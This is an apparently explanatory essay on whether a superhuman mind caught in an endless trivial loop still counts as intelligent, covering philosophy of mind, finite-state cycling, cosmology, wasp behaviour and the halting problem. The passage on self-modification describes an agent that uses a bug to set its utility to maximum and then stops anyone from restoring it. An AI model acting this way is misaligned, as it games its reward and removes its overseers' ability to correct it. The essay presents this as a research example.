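# Can a superhuman intelligence spend eternity in an endless loop and still count as intelligent?

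## What is being asked when we ask whether a looping mind is intelligent?

A superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a system that does better than the best humans at all or almost all intellectual tasks. Most writing about such systems concerns what they might accomplish, but one might instead repeat a single trivial step forever because it got stuck, preferred to, or rewrote its own program. The question of whether it would still count as intelligent has no founding paper. People debate it on mailing lists and forums, and an answer can draw on the philosophy of mind, decision theory and the mathematical theory of agents.

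Suppose a program called the Solver receives a hard question at each step. For the first T steps, it answers better than any human expert could. From step T+1 onwards, it prints 0 forever. Whether T is a hundred or a trillion, the zeros eventually outnumber the answers. Is the Solver intelligent at step T+1, and is it intelligent a trillion steps later?

The question is difficult partly because "intelligent" has more than one sense. "Superhuman" ranks one system above others. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes ranking from what people mean when they ask whether a machine is intelligent at all, and glosses the latter as "the possession of thought or reason". If the ranking goes by current output, the Solver clearly drops below a pocket calculator at step T+1. It is harder to say whether the Solver still has thought or reason while it prints zeros,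 and whether a ranking should go by current output.

### Agent loops and trivial loops

"Endless loop" sounds like a diagnosis, but every program that runs continuously is an endless loop. Here is the skeleton of an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it:

```
loop forever:
    x = read_input()
    a = choose(history, x)
    act(a)
```

And here is the Solver's behaviour after step T, written in the shortest way:

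```
loop forever:
    print(0)
```

An agent loop is the cycle of reading, choosing and acting. A thermostat runs one and, loosely speaking, so does a person. Commercial software can run one too. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a loop "like all AI agents" that takes a user's input and has a language model produce either a reply or a tool call. OpenAI's engineers also use the term, as in the title of Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). People generally don't consider a programming agent less intelligent because its outermost instruction is "loop forever".

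The program that only prints 0 is a trivial loop, meaning an endless cycle of a few steps whose output does not depend on any input. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is also trivial, even though it never prints the same number twice, because it too ignores all input. The dispute is about trivial loops, so an argument that treats all endless running as a defect does not address it.

"Does not depend on any input" is a claim about what would happen if the inputs were different, so a record of zeros cannot settle whether it is true. Suppose the Solver's `choose` step still works fully and returns 0 every time because 0 is the best answer to everything that has arrived so far. Some other input might have changed the output. Strictly, that Solver is still in an agent loop, although its printout looks like that of a trivial loop.

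### Three ways into the loop

The Solver might be stuck because its method can't answer question T+1. It prints 0 to mean "no answer yet", restarts the same attempt with the same settings, and fails again in the same way. The code that produced the earlier answers is still there, and deleting that question might get the old Solver back. A dispute about this kind of case arose on SL4, a mailing list for discussion of superhuman AI, after one participant argued that a mind with a fixed goal was in danger of looping forever. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that a mind which keeps trying the same thing in a pointless infinite loop is "a moron", not a fixed-goal mind, because a program can include methods for noticing a lack of progress and trying something else. Even if Powell is right, his argument applies only to a mind that lacks such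 methods, not to one that loops for some other reason.

The Solver might instead have chosen repetition as its best plan. Perhaps it values printed zeros for their own sake, or somebody rewards it for each one. At every step it considers the alternatives and concludes that another 0 is best. Nothing has malfunctioned, and an observer who called the Solver stupid might only be objecting to what it wants. Block allows for a similar case, in which a machine is intelligent but has no tendency to act intelligently because its programmers made it believe that doing so was against its interest.

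Or the Solver might have replaced its own code at step T with the two-line loop above, so that only a degenerate program runs from then on. Deleting a question will not help, because no method for answering questions remains. We now have to judge both the decision to rewrite, which a superhuman program made, and the program that resulted. Bostrom (2012) remarks in passing in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. That sounds right about the resulting program, but it leaves open whether the decision was stupid.

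The verdicts may differ because the cases differ in capacity, which is what a system could do in suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. A chess grandmaster who freezes over a position, one who loses every game on purpose for money, and a former grandmaster who has lost all knowledge of chess to a brain injury may get the same results, but few people would describe them in the same way. The comparison is limited because the Solver, unlike the frozen grandmaster, stays stuck forever. If no input it will ever receive can free it, then it has the capacity only in the sense that somebody could have intervened, though nobody ever will. Accounts of intelligence disagree about whether that is enough.

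### Goals, policies and self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) provides firmer definitions for some of these ideas. In the paper's model, an agent and its environment take turns. At step t, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The history is the growing list of actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

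A goal is whatever the agent is trying to bring about. A utility function makes the goal precise by giving each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Everitt and colleagues score each step between 0 and 1, according to the history so far, and add up the scores with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each further step into the future:

total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + …

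Discounting matters for endless loops because it keeps the sum finite. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, however long the agent runs. With the same γ, a point of utility ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now.

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own program, including its goals or its way of choosing actions. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy, or the utility function, that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself selects the one it already has. In their example of a bad case, an agent earns reward for playing chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". Every position then has maximum utility, and the agent's only remaining task is to stop anyone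 from changing the function back.

An agent can change its behaviour without modifying itself in this sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms respond differently as they gain experience, yet follow one policy throughout, because a policy already specifies what to do after every history. Likewise, "Answer questions for T steps, then print 0" is a single rule from histories to actions, and a programmer could have written it into the Solver on the first day. So an observer who sees only the printout cannot tell whether the Solver rewrote itself at step T or its program always contained the switch.

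### Why almost any goal makes the question harder

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If he is right, a superhuman intelligence could have a silly goal, so we can't dismiss the Solver that chose its loop just because its goal is silly.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. If a mind can want the digits of pi forever, it could presumably also want an endless row of zeros.

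Everitt and colleagues note that, where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. For the policy "print 0", it gives 1 for each printed 0, so the two-line loop earns the highest possible total and no superintelligence could score higher.

That does not make the two-line loop intelligent. The same construction would make a brick a perfect maximiser of lying still. On Bostrom's definition, intelligence lies in the reasoning that finds the means, and the loop does no reasoning. The orthogonality thesis does support the possibility of a mind with superhuman planning skill whose final goal a trivial loop would satisfy. Whether that mind would keep its planning skill, and whether it would count as intelligent while not using it, are further questions.

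Bostrom presents the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, and he adds in a footnote that building a superintelligence with some arbitrary goal need not be easy in practice. He also qualifies it with the remark about minds that want to be stupid, and Stuart Armstrong's later version leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks who cares about possibility in principle. He proposes an "interdependency thesis" instead, which holds that levels of intelligence and kinds of goals will be linked in strong and subtle ways in the actual world, so a superintelligence with a really stupid goal is very unlikely. He may be right, which would matter a great deal for forecasting what real systems will do but less for defining "intelligent", since one possible case is enough to test a definition.

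### Two accounts of intelligence, and a word with two meanings

On a behaviourist account, a system is intelligent because of what it does, or would do, in response to inputs, whatever happens inside it. This idea descends from logical behaviourism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the view that statements about mental states are equivalent in meaning to statements about behavioural dispositions. On that view, "Amelia is thirsty" means something like "if somebody offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". Block rejects behaviourism about intelligence, but first formulates it carefully for conversation, as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes. A behaviourist therefore has to decide what "would do" covers in the Solver's case. It could mean what the Solver would print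 if the next question were different, or what it would print if somebody repaired it first.

On a functional account, a system is intelligent because of how its inner processes fit together and what they do. This account comes from functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays in the whole system. Early functionalists pictured a mind as a table of rules such as "in state S, given input I, go to state S′ and produce output O", so the output depends on the inner state as well as the input. For example, believing that it will rain leads a person to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. A functionalist would therefore ask whether anything in the Solver still represents the question, weighs answers and selects one before it outputs 0, or whether the input goes unused.

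Unfortunately "functional" also has nearly the opposite use. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue for a "purely functional, black-box definition", by which they mean one that rests on inputs and outputs and leaves aside how the system produces them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call their approach "unabashedly functional" for the same reason: their formal measure scores an agent's performance across many environments and abstracts from its inner workings. In the vocabulary of the philosophy of mind, both proposals are behaviourist, and that is the better name for them here. (Sritriratanarak and Garcia do not quite keep to their own rule. Their formula for intelligence has a term for how well the system's internal model of the world matches the real one, and they admit that they have not shown how to measure it.)

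Philosophers have also coined terms for this double meaning. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calls a description by inputs and outputs alone "shallow functional" and reserves "functionalism proper" for the thesis that mental states depend on deeper, internal functions. The paper is about consciousness, but the distinction also applies to intelligence. Legg and Hutter are among its co-authors.

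Pelczar (2026), in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. Mainstream functionalists hold that a brain's internal wiring matters, so two systems could have identical inputs and outputs while only one of them had a mind. Input-output functionalists deny this. Unlike behaviourists, they look at the signals entering and leaving the brain rather than the body's behaviour. Pelczar defends a version of the input-output view, on which believing and other cognitive properties are input-output properties of a certain kind. Although he is a functionalist, he therefore agrees with behaviourists that what happens between the question and the 0 does not matter.

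## Would any mind that ran forever end up repeating itself?

A mind that runs forever must eventually repeat itself if its machine is deterministic (its present state determines its next one), has a fixed amount of memory, and receives no outside input. So if the Solver's zeros look unintelligent because they repeat, the same objection applies to many minds that nobody would call stupid.

### Why a finite machine must halt or cycle

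A state here means a complete description of the machine at one moment: every bit in memory, everything in the processor, and which instruction comes next. Suppose the machine has N possible states.

1. Run the machine and write down its state at the start and after every step: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. If it halts within N steps, there is nothing more to show. If it is still running after N steps, the list has N + 1 entries.
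3. Only N different states exist, so some state appears at least twice. Call two of its appearances sᵢ and sⱼ, with sᵢ the earlier.
4. The same state always leads to the same next state. So the state after sᵢ equals the state after sⱼ, the one after that matches too, and so on without end.
5. The machine therefore goes through the stretch from sᵢ to sⱼ forever. The shortest such stretch is its cycle, which is at most N steps long.

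A toy machine has ten states, the digits 0 to 9. At each step, it squares the current digit, adds 1 and keeps the last digit of the result. Starting from 3, it runs 3, 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 and so on. It never returns to 3 and never reaches 4, 8 or 9.

Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can be in. Ignoring the processor's own states, 10 bits allow 1,024 states and 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine taking a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to visit every state that 300 bits allow.

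Powell summarised this proof on SL4 to show that the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop, is solvable in principle for finite machines. The summary mistakenly multiplies the number of processor states by the square of the number of memory bits, rather than by 2 to the power of that number. For 300 bits, the square is 90,000, while the correct factor is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

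The proof still holds, since it only needs N to be finite. Powell also suggests that a machine mind could check its own code piece by piece, because a piece using a few mebibytes of memory would have "terabytes or less of possible states". But even one mebibyte is about 8.4 million bits, and the number of states those bits can take has about 2.5 million digits. Powell's figure may come from squaring the number of bits, which gives 70 trillion.

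Most machines would start repeating long before visiting all their states. *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* (Finch, 2022) gives about 0.78 times the square root of n as the average length of the longest cycle when a random rule assigns each of n states its successor. That is roughly 25 steps for 10 bits of memory and 10⁴⁵ steps for 300 bits. Real programs are not random rules, though, and a counter that adds 1 until it overflows goes through every value its memory can hold.

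### What escapes the proof

The proof fails if memory can grow, because N is then no longer fixed. A machine needs only about log₂ t bits to run for t steps without repeating a state, so each extra bit doubles the time it can last. To run forever without repeating a state, though, its memory must grow without limit.

The proof also fails if the mind receives fresh input, because the same state can then lead to different next states. But if the input comes from an environment that is itself finite, deterministic and closed, the mind and its environment together form one larger finite machine, which must cycle. Input can prevent repetition forever only if the outside world never stops supplying something new.

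A finite machine that makes a truly random choice at every step need not settle into a fixed cycle. It still has only N states, so it must keep returning to states it has been in before, but the order can vary.

### Could physics keep a mind supplied?

In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) made what was then a respectable case that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, and that a copy of a living creature, rescaled to run at a lower temperature, would have the same experiences more slowly.

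On these assumptions, a mind's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature and its power consumption to the temperature squared, so at half the temperature it thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power. But the maximum rate at which it can radiate waste heat is proportional to the temperature cubed, so below a certain temperature it could not shed heat as fast as it produced it. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for a growing share of the time while its radiator kept working.

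In his worked example, both temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Averaged over sleeping and waking, this gives:

- rate of thought ∝ t^(−3/8) × t^(−3/8) = t^(−3/4)
- power ∝ t^(−3/8) × t^(−6/8) = t^(−9/8)

A quantity that shrinks as t^(−p) has a finite total over all future time if p is greater than 1 and an infinite total otherwise. The mind's power use falls fast enough for its total to be finite, but its rate of thought does not, so it has infinitely many thoughts using finite energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of about eight hours of the sun's output.

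A mind could think forever and still have only finitely many different thoughts. Dyson called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory". A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms has a maximum size, so he proposed an analog one. For example, the angle between two stars could store a number, and as the stars drift apart, the angle becomes measurable to more digits. The capacity of such a memory grows with the logarithm of time. By the finite-state proof, a mind needs this kind of growth to avoid repeating itself, so one with enough of these units might never have to be in the same state twice, though it would acquire permanent new knowledge extremely slowly.

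Krauss and Starkman rejected the scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Observations in the late 1990s suggested that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) drives the acceleration, space has a minimum temperature, so a mind could not keep cooling, as it must to stretch finite energy over infinitely many thoughts. Hibernation also requires an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually fail while nobody is awake to repair it. They argued that in any expanding universe, a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, energy and information, however long it works. They also treated quantum randomness as a threat, because a large enough fluctuation would eventually destroy the mind.

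Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that use almost no energy because they never discard information. These might perform infinitely many operations, but a computer with finite memory eventually has to erase something before it can take in anything new. The only endless computation their argument leaves possible is one that keeps shuffling the same data. In *The Fate of Life in the Universe* (1999), a magazine version of the argument, they described such beings as having the same thoughts over and over, and asked, "It might be nirvana, but would it be living?" This is the finite-state result applied to a whole civilisation. They did not address the separate question of whether such a civilisation would be intelligent.

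Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, conceded that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital. A system of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up, and once the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can store information but can no longer process it. He thought an analog mind could avoid this. His example was a cloud of dust grains that spreads out as it cools, so that the number of quantum states open to each grain keeps rising and the memory grows without any new material. Dyson had already suggested this in letters to Krauss and Starkman, who answered in their 1999 magazine article that they believed life is digital in the long run. In 2001 he still expected new arguments from them.

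The universe's accelerating expansion is a bigger problem for Dyson than the digital argument. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that endless survival is impossible if the acceleration continues. This is not quite settled, because nobody knows what drives the acceleration, and *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of rival models, most of them dead ends for life. On present evidence, a physical mind would probably stop at some point, so it would have neither endless novelty nor an endless loop. The Solver would run out of power for its zeros too. "Forever" is therefore an idealisation, and if we grant the Solver unlimited time, we should probably also consider what a mind could do with unlimited memory.

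### Is there enough novelty to fill infinite time?

Unlimited memory would be of little use to a mind with nothing new to think about. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asks whether a mind far beyond the human level would run out of things worth doing. He answers that solving complex, novel problems is one kind of fun that need never end. He rules out the easy solution of switching off the mind's ability to notice repetition. Whether a mind should care about running out is a separate question about the value of boredom.

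But a more intelligent mind is also better at seeing two problems as the same. A person who has learned to solve a Rubik's Cube gets much less from another scrambled cube. A four-dimensional version might be a new puzzle to a human but not to a smarter mind. Yudkowsky grants that such a mind would tire of human problems sooner, but thinks each rise in intelligence opens up more new problems than it uses up. He offers the step from apes to humans as evidence.

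He bases his estimate of the computing power required on the number of possible problems, which grows exponentially with the length of the description allowed. One extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, from 1,024 strings of 10 bits to 2,048 strings of 11. If this count is a fair guide, the amount of fun available grows exponentially with intelligence, which is the reverse of the common worry that each further increase in fun would take exponentially more intelligence.

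The count may not be a fair guide. There are infinitely many multiplication sums, but a child who has learned long multiplication has in a sense finished with all of them. Most bit strings describe nothing interesting, and the count doesn't measure how much work a longer problem takes to solve. Yudkowsky admits that he has no mathematical proof that the problems a mind can understand grow exponentially with its intelligence. A commenter on his later post *Complex Novelty* also doubted the value of these problems, and could not see how the n-th arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than the n-th table leg turned on a lathe. Still, the essay makes it plausible that a lack of novelty would not stop a growing mind. A mind that stays the same size is worse off, since it can hold only finitely many descriptions.

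The essay also distinguishes repetition in a program's steps from repetition in what the program does as a whole. Yudkowsky imagines Carol, a person who carries out by hand each elementary step of a program that is a superintelligence enjoying itself. Carol would quickly get bored because she repeats the same few operations, even though the superintelligence is doing something new. So dull, repetitive steps don't show that the whole is dull.

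### Repetition or triviality?

If repetition alone kept a mind from counting as intelligent, every finite, deterministic, closed mind that ran forever would eventually fail to count. Someone might accept that, but suppose such a mind spends a thousand years working out a large part of mathematics from scratch, then returns to exactly the state it started in. It cannot remember the first pass, because a memory of it would make the state different. It then works everything out again by the same steps, so if the first pass involved reasoning, the second involves the same reasoning.

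A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided is thinking, even though many people have proved it before. A second pass through the same reasoning can likewise count as intelligent even though it discovers nothing, unless intelligence means adding to what is known. The zeros are different because a single turn of the Solver's two-line loop contains no reasoning. The objection to them would apply equally if the loop ran only once, so it must be that the loop is trivial, rather than that it repeats.

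It is tempting to put this in terms of length and say that a short cycle disqualifies a mind while an astronomically long one does not. Any exact limit would be arbitrary, as nothing important happens between 999,999 steps and a million. Seconds are no better as a measure, because the same program takes twice as long on a machine half as fast. A vague limit might be acceptable, since plenty of useful words have vague limits. But length fails even in clear cases, because anyone can pad a cycle:

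```
n = 0
loop forever:
    print(0)
    n = n + 1     (n returns to 0 after 2^300 steps)
```

This program only prints zeros and counts, yet its cycle is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps long, far longer than a thousand years of mathematics at a billion billion steps per second. With unlimited memory, it could count forever without repeating a state, and it would be no more intelligent. We can therefore infer hardly anything about a program's intelligence from a very long cycle. A very short cycle is good evidence of triviality, though, because two or three elementary steps leave little room for reasoning.

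Dependence on input better distinguishes a mind that repeats itself because nothing new reaches it from a trivial loop, which by definition ignores input. If the closed mathematician would take up a question passed into its box, then its cycle was a result of its isolation. The padded counter would go on printing zeros whatever arrived. This difference does not depend on the length of either cycle. Responding to input is not enough to establish intelligence, however, since a thermostat does so too.

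## Is getting stuck in a loop a sign of stupidity?

An animal can respond to its surroundings at every step and still look stuck. The usual example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her larva, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes in to inspect. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If somebody moves it a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

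The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this version in 1963, and Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, and Dennett asked whether people might be sphexish too, just less obviously. The argument in the story is that the wasp's careful routine never involved any thought, because an intelligent animal would notice that she had just inspected the burrow, and the wasp doesn't. By the same reasoning, the Solver's loop at step T+1 would mean that its earlier brilliant answers involved no thought either.

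### What the wasps did

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test and published his results in 1879. Wooldridge had probably taken it from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book mentions an American *Sphex* that did drag her prey straight in after a number of moves, but Wooldridge left this out. Fabre's own results were mixed too, and so were the later ones that Keijzer collected:

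| Observer | Wasps | Repeated inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | 40 by one wasp, without a change |
| Fabre, 1879 | same species, second colony | 2 or 3 by one wasp, then straight in |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | one *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | 4, 4 and 7, then straight in |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20, then straight in |
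| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | at most 3 or 4 |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 15 by twelve wasps, fewer by most others |

Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, moving the prey in random order to fifteen places 2 to 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the cycle by taking the prey into the burrow from one of those places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

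Wasps do repeat themselves, and repetition was the most common single result in Brockmann's test. But many wasps escape the loop, and none of these observers saw one repeat herself endlessly. Fabre's wasp was still repeating herself when he lost patience and stopped at forty repetitions.

Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought it helps prevent prey from getting stuck in the entrance. If an extra visit takes little effort and a blocked burrow could mean losing a larva, it is probably better to check too often than too rarely, especially since few wasps outside experiments have their prey moved fifteen times.

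The wasp also isn't in a trivial loop, because each repetition needed a new intervention. At the end of each full trial, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always took it in.

The wasps are also good at other parts of the job. Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei*, which repeated itself up to twenty times, looks after several nests at once. A single inspection of a nest affects how much food the wasp brings to it for the rest of that day and even the next. Teschner watched another wasp fail six times to pull in a caterpillar that kept sliding down a sandy slope. On the seventh try, she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs and got it in. A wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow is apparently failing to use one piece of information at one point in her routine, which is weak evidence about her other abilities.

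### Clark's worry about fixed goals

A far more capable mind might also get stuck. In the SL4 dispute of October 2009, John K. Clark feared this would happen to any mind with a fixed goal. He also thought that Alan Turing's work on the halting problem ruled out any general safeguard. Powell quotes him as saying that if there are limitations even with infinite memory, a real computer with finite memory must have them too.

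Clark repeated the core of this view in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a letter he sent to *Science* and posted online. He doubts that any intelligence, human or machine, could stay sane with a top goal it can never alter, because the goal might turn out to be impossible or ridiculous, or might put the mind into an infinite loop. He thinks this is why boredom evolved. When a train of thought seems to be leading nowhere, a bored person gives up and thinks about something more likely to be productive. He adds that human beings have no fixed top goal, not even self-preservation.

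The two halves of this argument are in tension. If Turing's result rules out every useful safeguard against loops, it also rules out boredom. And if boredom works well enough for people, something similar could presumably work for a machine with a fixed goal. Powell replied, roughly, that getting bored and giving up is computationally the same sort of thing as running a separate process that checks for a lack of progress.

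Powell also argues that a mind with a fixed goal can still change its means. A mind whose only goal is to reach the far side of a mountain can try the pass, then the tunnel, then the long way round, without changing that goal. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, had already complained, in reply to a post by Clark, that nobody in the discussion was distinguishing supergoals, which a mind has for their own sake, from subgoals, which it adopts as steps towards them. To get out of most dead ends, a mind only needs to become bored with a subgoal.

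Clark's 2002 post also fits badly with his later view. He argued there that an AI able to improve itself could also destroy itself, so it would need a hardwired sense of good and bad outcomes. He might say that a hardwired feeling is looser than a fixed goal, but boredom is a hardwired feeling too, so even his preferred mind depends on something it can't alter.

His case is stronger when the top goal itself is impossible and the mind cares about nothing else. Such a mind could keep inventing new methods and failing with each, and getting bored with the methods wouldn't make it drop the goal. But it would be odd to call that mind stupid if its methods are ingenious. The goal seems to be the problem. Being able to change goals doesn't guarantee escape from a loop either, since a mind could get bored with goal A, take up goal B, get bored with that, return to A, and repeat the cycle forever.

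### The halting problem

*Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007) points out that it is slightly misleading to attach Turing's name to the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop). His 1936 paper was about machines that compute the digits of real numbers, which generally have infinitely many digits, so a machine was supposed to run forever. It failed if it got into a loop and printed nothing more. By that standard, even a machine that prints zeros forever can succeed. For example, a machine that computes 1/4 as a decimal prints 25 after the decimal point and then endless zeros, all of them correct.

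To see why no program can solve the halting problem in general, suppose that somebody has written one. Call it `halts(p, x)`, and suppose that it always answers correctly whether program p stops on input x. Then anybody could write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

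The proof leaves open whether somebody can analyse any particular program. Clark's favourite example is a machine that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The Goldbach conjecture says there is no such number. When Clark first used the example in *Re: Immortality* (2000), nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture yet, so nobody could tell whether the machine would ever stop. But a proof of the conjecture would show that it never stops, without anyone having to run it.

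The textbook OpenDSA handles this better with another simple program, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. OpenDSA expresses confidence that somebody will eventually prove that this program stops for every starting number, but adds that there will always be another program we cannot analyse.

Powell's main objection was that undecidability requires unlimited memory, and he cited a published version of the finite-state proof in support. Clark had already faced this objection in 2000, when Dan Fabulich pointed out that it should be possible to work out the behaviour of a machine with finite tape on which to store its data. Clark answered that a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, has as much tape as it needs. He thereby conceded the point, because as much tape as it needs, with no upper limit, is unlimited memory. A real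 Goldbach machine with 300 bits for its current number would run out of room at about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

`contrary` causes no trouble for finite machines if the checker uses more memory than the programs it judges. Suppose a checker correctly judges every program that runs in m bits of memory. `contrary` leads to a contradiction only if it is one of those programs. But it contains the checker, so if the checker needs more than m bits, `contrary` does too. The argument therefore shows only that a perfect checker for all programs of m bits must itself use roughly m bits or more.

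So Clark was right that real computers have limitations here, but his argument doesn't show why. A mind could in principle contain a perfect checker for programs much smaller than itself, but a perfect checker for every program its own size would leave little or no room for anything else.

### Why exact detection rarely helps

Powell cited a proof whose authors conceded that it gives no practical method, because the number of states is normally so huge. *the halting problem has nothing to do with computers* (2019) makes the general point that whether a question is decidable is very different from whether a program can feasibly decide it.

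Memory is the smaller obstacle. Powell's method marks off every state the machine visits, which soon fills any disk, but another method needs only about twice the program's own memory. It runs two copies of the program side by side, one twice as fast as the other, and compares their states after each round. If the program is in a cycle, the fast copy will eventually catch up with the slow one. For the ten-state machine that runs 3, 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 0 and so on, both copies are on 7 after six rounds.

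Time is a bigger problem. The checker cannot detect a repetition before it happens, unless it can analyze the program well enough to prove that one is coming. With 300 bits of memory, a random rule's longest cycle typically takes 10⁴⁵ steps, which would last about 3 × 10¹⁹ years even at a billion billion steps a second.

Many real loops are much simpler. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that people can attach to an application that has stopped responding. Jolt records the program's state at the start of each turn of a loop and reports an infinite loop if two turns in a row begin in the same state. It detected seven of the eight infinite loops tested but missed the eighth because its state changed on every turn, as it would in a program that prints zeros while counting.

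Jolt can also force a program out of its loop, and in every application tested this gave more useful output than shutting the program down. For two of the eight loops, the output matched that of the developers' later corrected version. Carbin and colleagues show that a crude check can rescue a stuck program without solving the halting problem or repairing the bug.

A mind, though, needs to check whether it is making progress rather than whether it will halt, because a test for halting would flag every healthy agent loop. Powell's proposal to test a mind's code piece by piece also fails to measure progress, because every function might finish promptly while the mind keeps calling the same functions in the same order and gets nowhere.

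### What a time limit can do

If the Solver can't tell which questions would take it forever, the simplest alternative is a time limit. Suppose it would need 50 minutes for question A and 61 minutes for question B, and would work on question C forever. Without a limit, it answers A and B but never gets past C. With a limit of one hour per question, it answers A, abandons B a minute too early, wastes an hour on C and goes on to the next question.

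Powell is right that this Solver no longer gets stuck. The timer only counts, so nothing in question C can trap it, and it doesn't depend on determining whether C has an answer. The timer going off also doesn't change the Solver's goal, which is still to answer questions.

Clark is right that the timer cannot tell B from C. A longer limit would let B finish, but another question might need one minute more than the new limit. With unlimited memory, no program can correctly determine for every such question whether it will eventually end. With limited memory a program could, but for a large machine this might take longer than anyone can wait.

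The Solver can do better by returning to unanswered questions. Suppose it gives each one an hour, later two hours, then four, and works on other questions in between. If it starts afresh each time, it answers B after 2 hours and 1 minute of work on it. If a question needs T hours, where T is more than 1, the failed attempts take less than 2T hours altogether and the successful one takes T, so the total is less than 3T. The Solver eventually answers every question that its method can answer, and no question blocks the others.

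The drawback is that the Solver will keep returning to C forever, making longer and longer attempts. This is a kind of repetition, but mathematicians also return to old problems after a break, and few people think them stupid for it.

How long a mind should persist must depend on the task. In *The Turing Option*, a novel by Harry Harrison and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, a programmer gives a robot detectors for progress but refuses to set its priorities in advance, because conditions will change. He makes it learn its priorities from records of how well its parts have performed. It seems reasonable that boredom in a good mind would have to work this way. It would be a guess about whether more effort will help, and it would improve with experience but sometimes be wrong.

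### Language models that repeat themselves

Language models can be competent and still get stuck in loops. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and some get stuck repeating a sentence until they reach their length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in nine reasoning models whose weights anyone can download.

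They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. For each problem, they collected 20 responses from each model at each of six temperature settings. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

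All nine models looped at low temperature. The rates varied with the model and the problem:

- A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) looped in 76% of responses, against 37% for the version with 32 billion.
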